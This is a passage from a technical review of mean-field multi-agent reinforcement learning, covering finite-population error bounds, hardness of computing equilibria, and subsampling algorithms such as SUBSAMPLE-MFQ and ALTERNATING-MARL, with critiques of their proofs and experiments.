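The input has to be a rule rather than a single action. If a function scored "move" and "stay" separately for an agent at A, one would score higher and every agent at A would choose it. Either all 80% would move or none would, and neither gives an even split. Q-learning depends on the dynamic programming principle, according to which the value of a decision is the reward now plus the best value obtainable from the state it leads to. *Dynamic Programming Principles for Mean-Field Controls with Learning* (Gu, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where a badly chosen Q-function breaks this principle, and proves that the principle holds for the lifted function. If neither rewards nor transitions depend on the population, the lifted function is the average of the ordinary Q-values over all agents.

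### The error for a finite population

In an infinite population, exactly 30% of the agents move. With 100 agents, 80 of them decide independently with probability 0.375, so 30 move on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The next share at A then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.043, which falls to 0.0043 with 10,000 agents. *Mean-Field Controls with Q-learning for Cooperative MARL* (2020) proves that the error from treating a cooperative N-agent problem as a mean-field control problem is of order 1/√N, the same rate at which these fluctuations shrink. The actual loss can be smaller. In the example, the reward is flat near its peak, so with 100 agents the fluctuations reduce the next step's expected reward by only 0.0075, and this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

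The paper's learning algorithm, MFC-K-Q, stores values for a grid of distributions and rules and estimates the values in between from nearby grid points. The number of samples it needs does not depend on N. However, each sample is one step of the whole population, so a simulator that moves agents one by one still does N times as much work per sample as it would for a single agent.

The order 1/√N also omits a constant. If the dynamics can multiply a small error in the distribution by L at every step, the error can grow by a factor of L^t over t steps. Discounting by γ keeps the sum of these errors bounded only if γL is below 1. This is one reason such guarantees, including that of Mondal and colleagues for local policies, require a small discount factor.

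### What the distribution keeps and the mean action loses

The table gives the number of entries in each critic's input for agents with ten places and five actions:

| Critic | Input | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Joint observation and joint action | 1,500 | 15,000 |
| MF-Q | Joint observation, own action and mean action | 1,010 | 10,010 |
| Lifted Q | Population distribution and rule | 60 | 60 |

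The lifted function also retains information about which actions agents take in each state, which the mean action loses. In an infinite population, the share of agents in each state-action pair is the share in that state multiplied by the rule's probability of choosing that action there.

Many mean-field games use a distribution over states alone, so rewards cannot depend directly on what the other agents are doing. Giving each agent extra states that record its last action gets around this. With ten places and five actions, the ten states become as many as 50, so the distribution can be as large as one over states and actions together.

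### The size of a table over distributions

The population distribution has a fixed number of entries, but a table over its possible values can still be very large. A table indexed by the number of agents in each state-action pair has on the order of N^(|S||A|) entries for N agents. With ten pairs and 100 agents, this gives 100^10 = 10^20 entries, compared with 10^100 for the joint list. This bound is loose because the counts must add up to N, but the 4.3 × 10^12 count vectors that remain would still fill 17 terabytes at four bytes each. The gap widens as agents are added. With 1,000 agents, the joint list grows to 10^1,000 entries and the count table to about 2.9 × 10^21.

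Alternatively, one can round the shares to a fixed grid, as in the tabular algorithms that *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* describes. If every share is a multiple of 10% and there are ten categories, a population of any size has only 92,378 possible distributions, the same number as ten agents. Rounding introduces an error, and halving the step to 5% raises the number of distributions to about ten million. Using a random subset of the agents also shrinks the table.

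In 2021, Li, Wang and colleagues avoided the table by using neural networks in MF-PPO, a mean-field version of proximal policy optimization. Proximal policy optimization is a standard method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The actor and critic in MF-PPO both ignore the order of the agents. Li and colleagues proved that MF-PPO converges to the best policy and that the number of samples it needs does not depend on the number of agents. In the particle games, it beat existing methods with fewer parameters. This advantage comes from the same symmetry that PIC uses in its critic, but MF-PPO adds a convergence guarantee.

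### Learning a shorter summary

Rewards often depend on much less than the full distribution. Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, assume that the population matters only through d numbers,

m = Σ_(x,a) ν(x, a) f(x, a)

where ν(x, a) is the share of agents in state x taking action a, and f is an unknown function that returns d numbers. This is the Deep Sets form with an average in place of the sum. The full distribution is the special case in which f has one entry for every state-action pair.

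The test game is a delivery network with five origins, five destinations and two layers of four nodes in between. An agent's state is its origin and destination, and its action is one node in each layer, so there are 25 × 16 = 400 state-action pairs. Travel time on each link grows with its traffic, so all an agent needs to know about the others is the traffic load on each of the 56 links.

Makkar and colleagues trained six models to predict rewards from recorded data. Each record contained one agent's route and reward and a random sample of up to 1,024 agents. The models differed only in how they processed the sample:

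- The single-agent model ignored it.
- The raw-mean model averaged the agents' origins, destinations and actions and then passed the average through a network.
- The learned model passed each agent through a network first and then averaged.
- The full-distribution model received the share of agents in each of the 400 pairs.
- Two reference models received the true link loads, one calculated from the sample and the other from the whole population.

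The raw mean gives the loads on the 16 middle links but not on the 40 outer ones, because it contains the number of agents that start at the first origin and the number that pass through a given node, but not the number that do both. When the sample contained a single agent, the order of the two steps made no difference because there was nothing to average. With 200,000 records and 1,024 sampled agents, the reference models predicted rewards best, followed by the learned model, the raw mean and the single-agent model. The policies computed from these predictions had the same ranking by exploitability.

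The full distribution did worse than the learned summary on average, even though it omits nothing. A sample of 1,024 agents puts only about 2.6 in each of 400 categories, so each share is off by roughly 60%. The same sample puts about 51 agents on each link from an origin, which cuts the error to about 14%. Makkar and colleagues limited all models to the same number of parameters and training budget, and acknowledge that a larger budget or another architecture might change the result.

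They prove that the exploitability of the learned policy shrinks with the square root of both the number of records and the number of sampled agents. The proof assumes that the true model is among a finite set of candidates and that the data cover the relevant behaviour. The algorithm in the proof requires too much computation to run, and the experiment tests only how it learns the summary, in a one-step game.

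In longer games, two populations can have the same summary now and different ones later, so the same action in the same state can have different values. Makkar and colleagues therefore use the whole sequence of future summaries as an input to the value function. MF-Q has a similar problem, because the others' later actions cannot be inferred from the current mean action.

### When some agents do not act

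The mean action also requires every agent to act at every step. Drivers on a motorway between two exits have no decision to make, and neither do customers in a queue. Shan Yang argues that the mean action is then undefined, but the population distribution always exists because every agent still has an observation. Substituting each idle agent's last action would introduce an error that does not vanish as N grows.

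The mean action could still be defined by treating waiting as an action, so "undefined" is a little strong. But if one agent in 100 acts, the mean action would be 99% waiting, which gives almost no information about the situation. An MF-Q agent would have to get the rest from the global state.

In Yang's framework, called Temporal Mean Field, B of the N agents act at each step and the others change passively. The distribution follows the rule

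μ_{t+1}(o) = Σ_o′ μ_t(o′) [ (B/N) Σ_a π(a | o′, μ_t) P(o | o′, a, μ_t) + (1 − B/N) P_0(o | o′, μ_t) ]

where o and o′ are observations and P_0 describes what happens to idle agents. If B = N, this is the update of ordinary mean-field models. In the example with 80% of agents at A, let the same rule apply but suppose that only ten of 100 agents act while the rest stay put. The share that moves is then 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.375 = 0.03, so 77% are at A in the next step and not 50%.

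The learning algorithm, TMF-PG, runs the current policy, records the sequence of distributions, and improves the policy as if this sequence were fixed. It then repeats the process with the new policy.

#### How far the guarantees reach

Yang proves that an equilibrium exists for any batch size B, assuming only that rewards, transitions and policies are smooth. The claim that the equilibrium is unique is less secure. It relies on a monotonicity condition meant to express that crowding lowers an agent's value, but the inequality is written with the opposite sign, which would suit costs. The theorem also requires the constant η in this condition to exceed a threshold. The proof is meant to show that two different equilibria would force η below the threshold, but its steps never use the fact that they are equilibria. The same steps appear to apply to any two distributions, in which case no game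 with more than one observation could satisfy the theorem's conditions. The convergence proof for TMF-PG assumes the same conditions.

The bound on exploitability does not need uniqueness. It is of order 1/√N as long as a number α is below 1:

α = (B/N) c + (1 − B/N) c_0

Here c and c_0 measure how much of a difference between two distributions remains after a step of acting and a step of idling. Yang states that the constant in the bound does not depend on B, but it contains the factor (2 − α)/(1 − α), and α depends on B. If idle agents stay where they are, c_0 is 1. With c = 0.5 and 100 agents, the factor is then 3 when all agents act and 201 when only one does. With one acting agent, the factor grows in proportion to N, which outweighs the division by √N. The weakness probably lies in the proof, which adds the noise of N moving agents at every step even if only one moves.

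#### Choosing resources and joining queues

In the first experiment, agents arrive in batches and permanently choose one of five resources. Each agent receives its resource's value (0.5, 0.75, 1, 1.25 or 1.5) minus the square of the share of agents that choose it. With 100 agents, TMF-PG earned between 1.109 and 1.158 per agent for every batch size from 1 to 100. A short-sighted policy that always takes the resource with the highest current reward earned 1.107 when agents arrived one at a time, but 0.5 when all arrived together, because every agent chose the most valuable resource.

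Yang describes TMF-PG's result as above 70% of what agents would earn without congestion, but the equilibrium payoff and the best possible average are better benchmarks. In equilibrium, 62.5% of a large population choose the best resource, 37.5% choose the second best, and all of them earn 1.109. The best possible average is about 1.17, which requires some agents to accept a resource that pays less. TMF-PG's best results are above the equilibrium payoff, which is good for the group but means that the agents were not at an equilibrium, since some could have gained by switching.

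Yang also compared the predicted sequence of distributions with simulations for batches of one. The error fell from 0.019 with 50 agents to 0.003 with 2,000, a factor of 6.3, which is consistent with 1/√N scaling. For the case where few agents act, this comparison is better evidence than the proof.

The second experiment is a game with five servers and 80 steps. Agents join a queue, collect a reward when the server has finished with them, and then choose again, so the number of agents that act varies from step to step. If a queue exceeds the server's capacity, service slows to a fifth of its normal speed. The most rewarding server has the smallest capacity, three agents when the population is 50. With 50 agents, TMF-PG earned 8.29 per agent and the short-sighted policy 6.38. With 100 agents they earned 4.59 and 3.80, and with 150 TMF-PG's lead shrank to 10%. The lead shows the value of anticipating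 queues, but the experiment included no other learning method, so it does not show that the distribution is a better input than the alternatives.

### When the infinite population misleads

A policy computed for infinitely many agents may be a poor one for the real population. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, examine this for mean-field games. Their upper bound on exploitability in a game with H steps is of order

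H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N)

where L is the most that one step can magnify a difference between two distributions. If L is 1, the bound is of order H³/√N. If L is greater than 1, it grows exponentially with the horizon.

They then construct a game in which the exponential growth is real. Each agent starts on the left or the right with equal probability. On every even step, it chooses action A or B and moves to one of four temporary states, which record its side and its action. On the next step, it returns to the left or the right. The probability of going left depends only on x, the share of agents that were on the left. This probability is 1/2 when x is 1/2 and rises eight times as fast as x until it reaches 1.

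In an infinite population, x is exactly 1/2 and stays there for ever. In a finite one, chance puts a few more agents on one side, and each round of two steps multiplies the imbalance by eight. The table starts from an imbalance of one standard deviation and ignores any later randomness:

| Agents | Start | After 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
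| 10,000 | 0.505 | 0.54 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5005 | 0.504 | 0.532 | 0.756 | 1 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the population by 100 delays the collapse by only about one round. Once all agents are on the same side, they stay together.

This lowers the agents' reward. The main part of the reward for choosing A is the share of agents on the agent's own side divided by the share on the more crowded side. For choosing B, it is the share on the other side divided by the share on the more crowded side. Both actions therefore earn 1 when the sides are equal. A small extra reward favours whichever action fewer agents chose, so the only equilibrium of the infinite game is to choose between A and B at random with equal probability. When everyone is on one side, however, A earns 1 and B earns 0. The random choice then earns half of what A earns, and the agents lose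 this amount every two steps until the game ends.

Yardim and colleagues conclude that the exploitability is of order H unless N is at least of order 2^H. That is about a million agents for 20 steps and about 10^15 for 50 steps. The finite game is not hard in itself, since always choosing A is nearly optimal once the agents have gathered, but the infinite game gives the wrong policy.

The policies in this result depend only on an agent's own state and the time. An agent that also received the actual distribution as input could detect that all the agents had gathered on one side. But that distribution never occurs in the equilibrium of the infinite game, so the equilibrium would not specify a response. The agent would have to learn one from finite populations.

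For infinite-horizon games with discount factor γ, Yardim and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error of order N^(−log₂(1/γ)) when γ is above about 0.71. If the error shrinks as 1/√N, halving it takes four times as many agents. If it shrinks at the rate of the lower bound, halving it takes about 96 times as many for γ = 0.9 and about 6 × 10^20 times as many for γ = 0.99.

### The difficulty of computing an equilibrium

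A mean-field approximation can be accurate but too hard to compute to be useful. Yardim and colleagues prove that finding an approximate equilibrium of a mean-field game is PPAD-complete in general. PPAD is a class of search problems that includes finding a Nash equilibrium of an ordinary game. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and researchers widely believe that no algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

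One of the proofs turns any two-player game into a mean-field game with two steps. Half of the population plays the part of the first player and the other half that of the second. In the first step, each agent moves to a state that stands for one of its player's strategies. In the second, it receives the average payoff of this strategy against the strategies that the other half has chosen. The shares of agents in these states then act as the two players' mixed strategies, and an equilibrium of the mean-field game is an equilibrium of the original one. The transitions do not depend on the population at all, and the rewards are linear in the distribution. (This version leaves room for algorithms that are fast at a fixed accuracy. For more general rewards, the problem is hard even at a fixed accuracy.)

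In games without a final step, just finding a distribution that stays the same under a given policy is PPAD-complete, even without checking whether the policy is good.

Additional assumptions restore good behaviour, and different assumptions solve different problems:

| Assumption | Error for N agents | Computing an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth rewards and transitions only | Can stay large unless N is of order 2^H | PPAD-complete |
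| Transitions do not depend on the population | Of order H³/√N | Still PPAD-complete |
| The same, with monotone rewards | Of order H³/√N | Known algorithms converge |

Transitions that do not depend on the population are non-expansive, meaning that a step never increases the difference between two distributions. Non-expansive dynamics also restore the 1/√N rate in discounted games, with a constant of order 1/(1 − γ)³. Rewards are monotone if, roughly, a state gives a lower reward as it becomes more crowded. Agents then spread out and move towards a single equilibrium, which can be found by methods such as fictitious play, where agents repeatedly respond to the average of past behaviour. Many algorithms for discounted games instead assume that the dynamics shrink differences between distributions, and add a term to the reward that favours random behaviour. This makes the computation tractable,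 but the result is the equilibrium of a slightly different game.

These hardness results concern games, where the solution has to be an equilibrium. A planner in mean-field control only has to maximize an objective, but still needs the computation to search over distributions and rules.

Yang's resource game meets both conditions, because an agent gets the resource it chooses whatever the others do, and crowded resources give lower rewards. Congestion on roads and in delivery networks is similar as long as it affects only travel times. The queueing game is less favorable, because a few extra agents in a queue can cut the service rate to a fifth of what it was, and the longer queue then keeps more agents waiting. In such a system, success with 150 agents over 80 steps doesn't guarantee success over longer horizons.

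## Learning from a random subset of agents

A table over population distributions stores counts instead of lists, but it still grows very large with the population. One way around this is to learn as if there were only k agents, then have each agent act on a random sample of the real population. *Mean-Field Sampling for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which Anand, Karmarkar and Qu first posted in 2024, does this with an algorithm called SUBSAMPLE-MFQ. They prove that the reward it loses shrinks in proportion to 1/√k and hardly depends on population size.

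### One global agent and many local agents

The team consists of one global agent, such as a dispatcher in a warehouse, and n exchangeable local agents, such as robots. The global agent has a state s_g and an action a_g, and local agent i has a state s_i and an action a_i. Chance and the global agent's own state and action determine its next state. For a local agent, the global state matters too, alongside its own state and action. The whole team receives the reward

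r = r_g(s_g, a_g) + (1/n) Σ_i r_l(s_i, s_g, a_i)

No local agent's transition or reward depends directly on another local agent's state or action, so robots in this model can't block each other or carry a load together. They affect each other only through the dispatcher, whose actions depend on their positions. A robot needs to know where the others are only to predict what the dispatcher will do next.

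In an earlier algorithm by Anand and Qu, from *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Global Decision Making* (2024), only the global agent acts. If the local agents also act, the table is larger because it has to include the number of agents for each combination of state and action, instead of for each state alone.

### Learning with k agents, acting with n

During learning, SUBSAMPLE-MFQ simulates the global agent with k local agents and averages the local rewards over k instead of n. Its table has one entry for each combination of global state, global action and counts of the k agents in each state-action pair. To update an entry, the algorithm draws m next states from the simulator, looks up the best value in each, and sets the entry to the reward plus γ times the average of these values. It repeats this for the whole table until the values settle. Unlike in MFC-K-Q, the simulator never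 has to run n agents, but it must be able to start from any situation.

The result is a policy for a team of k + 1 agents. The real team has n + 1, and it uses the policy as follows at every step:

1. The global agent picks k local agents at random, looks up the best joint action for that group and carries out its own part.
2. Each local agent picks k − 1 others at random, forms a group with them and also carries out only its own part.

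With 1,000 local agents, 1,001 overlapping groups each produce a plan, and every agent ignores the parts of its plan that belong to others.

### Why the loss shrinks as 1/√k

An opinion poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one, and the same holds for random samples of agents. If half of 1,000 robots are in one zone, the share in a random sample of ten is typically off by 0.16, and in a sample of 50 by 0.07. These errors are almost the same with a million robots.

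The proof then carries the sampling error through the Q-function. Let F and F′ be two distributions of local agents over state-action pairs, and let TV(F, F′) be their total variation distance, the share of agents that they place differently. Because the reward averages local terms, it differs between the two by at most 2‖r_l‖ · TV(F, F′), where ‖r_l‖ is the largest local reward. Each local agent moves independently of the others, so the difference does not grow from one step to the next. Adding up the discounted differences gives

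|Q(F) − Q(F′)| ≤ 2‖r_l‖ / (1 − γ) · TV(F, F′)

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast the function can change. Unlike the guarantees in the previous section, this one doesn't need a small discount factor to offset growing errors, because errors can't grow in this model.

Slightly wrong Q-values lead to a slightly worse action at every step, and adding up these losses contributes another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The final bound on the lost reward is

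r̃ / (1 − γ)² · √( (n − k + 1) / (2nk) · ln(…) ) + 4/√k

where r̃ is the largest possible reward per step, and the logarithm contains the numbers of states and actions and a power of k. The population size enters only through (n − k + 1)/n, which is close to 1 when k is much smaller than n. The last term covers the noise from simulating a limited number of next states.

The bound is useful for its rate, but its value can be too large to be informative. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.9, each local agent has ten places and five actions, and the global agent has five actions. No policy can then lose more than 10, but with 1,000 agents the bound is about 58 for k = 50 and falls below 10 only when k exceeds about 720.

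The proof also understates the sampling error. It bounds the largest error in any single category and treats half of that as the total variation distance. That distance is half the sum of the errors over all categories. With 50 equally common categories and a sample of 50 agents out of 1,000, it is typically about 0.35, but the proof's formula implies that it is below 0.13 with 95% probability. The 1/√k rate probably still holds, because the team's reward is an average of bounded numbers, and a sample estimates such an average equally well however many categories there are.

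### Table size against accuracy

The table below gives the number of count vectors for two kinds of local agent. The full Q-table is larger by a constant factor equal to the number of combinations of global state and action.

| Local agents counted | 1/√k | Two places, two actions | Ten places, five actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45 | 56 | 3.2 million |
| 10 | 0.32 | 286 | 6.3 × 10^10 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 23,426 | 5.0 × 10^28 |
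| 1,000 (everyone) | 0.03 | 1.7 × 10^8 | 5.5 × 10^84 |

For the simple agents, a sample of 50 takes little computation and makes the table about 7,000 times smaller. For agents with ten places and five actions, even a sample of ten is too large for an ordinary computer. Increasing the sample from five agents to ten reduces 1/√k by 29% but makes the table about 20,000 times larger. Sampling removes n from the size of the table, but the exponent still depends on the number of states and actions per agent.

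Having several types of agent makes this worse. SUBSAMPLE-MFQ can handle types by making them part of an agent's state, but with three types, ten places and five actions, there are 150 state-action pairs. The table for ten agents then grows from 6.3 × 10^10 count vectors with one type to 2.1 × 10^15 with three.

Anand, Karmarkar and Qu highlight the choice of k on the order of log n. The table then grows as a power of log n, whereas an exact table over distributions grows as a power of n, and the loss still tends to zero. But the loss falls very slowly. Using natural logarithms, k is about 7 for a thousand agents and 14 for a million, so 1/√k falls only from 0.38 to 0.27. The exponential speed-up they report also compares methods of different accuracy, since the exact table has no sampling error. The result does not require k to grow with n, so a user can choose the largest k that fits in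 memory. Halving the loss takes four times as many sampled agents, whatever the population size.

### The experiments

Both experiments are small, and each table update used 20 simulated next states. In constrained exploration, eight local agents move on a 6 × 6 grid. The global agent earns rewards for moving up and down, and each local agent earns 6 for sharing a row with it and 2 for every cell of distance from it. Rewards rose with k, but for k below 8 they were only slightly lower than with all eight agents. Each local agent has 36 × 4 = 144 state-action pairs, so the table for k = 8 would need at least 8 × 10^14 entries. The server had 12 GB of memory, so the experiment must have used something more compact than the published algorithm.

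The other experiment adapts the Gaussian squeeze, with 8 and 50 agents. The original game does not fit the model, because its reward depends on the sum of all choices and not on an average of local terms. In the new version, each agent has between one and four vehicles in its lane and chooses a number from 0 to 4. The global state s_g is the average number of vehicles, rounded up, and the local reward is

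s_i · exp(−(s_i − s_g)² / 4) − max(s_i, a_i)

Rewards again rose with k, and learning with a small k took far less time. But in the published formulas, an agent's choice has no effect on the next state, and choosing 0 is always optimal. An agent could therefore act optimally without knowing anything about the others, so the gain from a larger k cannot come from better information about them. It may come from less noise in the learned values. The formulas also make the global state depend on the local states, which the model rules out.

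### Rare agents, thresholds and messages

A random sample often misses a small group. If ten of 1,000 robots have broken down, a sample of five contains none of them 95% of the time, a sample of ten 90% and a sample of 50 about 60%. The guarantee still holds, because ten robots can change the average of 1,000 local rewards by at most 1% of its range. The guarantee becomes weak when a rare event has a very large negative reward. If a broken robot's reward is −100 and a working one's is 1, the ten breakdowns cancel out the rewards of all the others. The bound, which is proportional to the largest absolute reward, becomes about 100 times looser.

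The model cannot represent rewards with a threshold. In the organization game, the finances depend on whether more workers choose "group" than "self", which an average of separate local terms cannot express.

Sampling can also take more messages than sharing every agent's state. At every step, the global agent needs k states and each of the n local agents needs k − 1, which makes n(k − 1) + k messages, or 9,010 for 1,000 local agents and k = 10. If every local agent instead reported its state to the global agent, which then broadcast the counts, 1,000 reports and one broadcast would give everyone the exact distribution of states. Agents could then draw their samples from it. Anand, Karmarkar and Qu acknowledge that sampling may be a bottleneck. They suggest a heuristic, without a guarantee, that divides the local agents into groups of k whose members use each other as their sample, while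 the global agent follows the majority of the groups' recommendations.

### Sampling neighbours by their influence

*Graphon Mean-Field Subsampling for Cooperative Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lets agents interact directly. A function, the graphon, assigns each pair of agents a weight that could, for example, decrease with distance. An agent's transitions and rewards depend on the weighted distribution of the other agents' states. Each agent samples κ others with probabilities proportional to the weights.

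Uniform sampling would fail if, for example, only the ten nearest of 999 other robots affected a given robot. A uniform sample of ten would miss all ten nearby robots 90% of the time. Weighted sampling would pick only from those ten, but the agent has to know the weights.

The paper again gives a loss of order 1/√κ, but this guarantee is less convincing because the bound grows only in proportion to L_P, which measures how strongly the neighbours' distribution affects an agent's transitions. In the game that Yardim and colleagues constructed, a small imbalance grows eightfold every round, so its effect over a long horizon can exceed any fixed multiple of L_P. The result probably needs a further condition, such as a discount factor small enough to outweigh this growth.

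As evidence that its rate cannot be improved, the paper also notes that the rate matches a tight bound of order 1/√n from the 2018 paper on mean-field Q-learning. But that bound doesn't contain the number of agents. Proving that no method of this kind can do better remains an open problem, which the paper lists as future work.

### Alternating best responses

Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, return to the model with a global agent and remove the messages between local agents. The global agent observes its own state and the states of k local agents, which it chooses anew at every step. Each local agent observes only its own state and the global state. At each step, therefore, k local agents report their states and the global agent broadcasts its own.

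With so little information, the agents generally cannot carry out the best joint policy. The aim is instead an approximate Nash equilibrium. Neither the global agent nor the local agents, which all share one policy, can then raise the team's expected reward by more than a small amount while the other side's policy stays fixed. The algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, searches for one as follows:

1. It fixes the local policy and trains the global agent in a simulation with k local agents.
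2. It fixes the global policy and trains the local one. A single robot does not face an ordinary decision problem, because the dispatcher's action depends on k robots. The algorithm therefore simulates k copies of the robot and splits each step into k smaller ones, in each of which one copy acts.
3. After each round of training, it compares the estimated values of the new and old policies. It accepts a clear improvement, rejects a clear deterioration and stops if the difference is within a tolerance.

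Because the local policy determines the local actions, the global agent's table needs to count agents only by state, not by state and action. With ten places and five actions, this cuts the number of count vectors from 6.3 × 10^10 to 92,378 for k = 10, and from 5.0 × 10^28 to 1.3 × 10^10 for k = 50.

The process must end because all agents share one reward, so every accepted change raises the same total, which has an upper limit. Anand and Karmarkar prove that the result is an equilibrium to within an error of order 1/√k.

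However, an equilibrium can be far from the best outcome. Suppose robots earn 5 each in zone A and 10 each in zone B, but only in the zone that the dispatcher prioritizes. If the robots always stay in A and the dispatcher always prioritizes A, neither side gains by changing alone, but the team earns half of what it could.

The tolerance is also far too large in practice. With γ = 0.95, a policy's total discounted reward is at most 20 times the largest reward per step. With k = 50 and five zones, the algorithm accepts a change only if it improves the total by about 1,500 times that per-step reward. It would therefore return its initial policies, which satisfy the guarantee trivially. Such an improvement is possible only when k exceeds 300,000. Anand and Karmarkar say that their simulations do not use the theory's conservative constants.

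One simulation has 1,000 robots in five zones and a dispatcher that chooses which zone gets priority. Robots earn most in the priority zone, but their attempts to move to a neighbouring zone succeed only 11% to 14% of the time, so the dispatcher's main task is to find the most crowded zone. Anand and Karmarkar tested every k from 1 to 50, with 15 random seeds each. Rewards generally rose with k and then levelled off, while running time increased sharply. With k = 35, the dispatcher chose the most crowded zone more than twice as often as with k = 1.

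In the other simulation, neural networks replace the tables, and 500 robots start on a line in two clusters of 55% and 45%. Rewards rose with k up to 75, the largest value tested, but the gains diminished. A dispatcher that follows the majority of its first sample would pick the larger cluster 55% of the time if it sampled one robot, about 73% with 35 and about 83% with 75.
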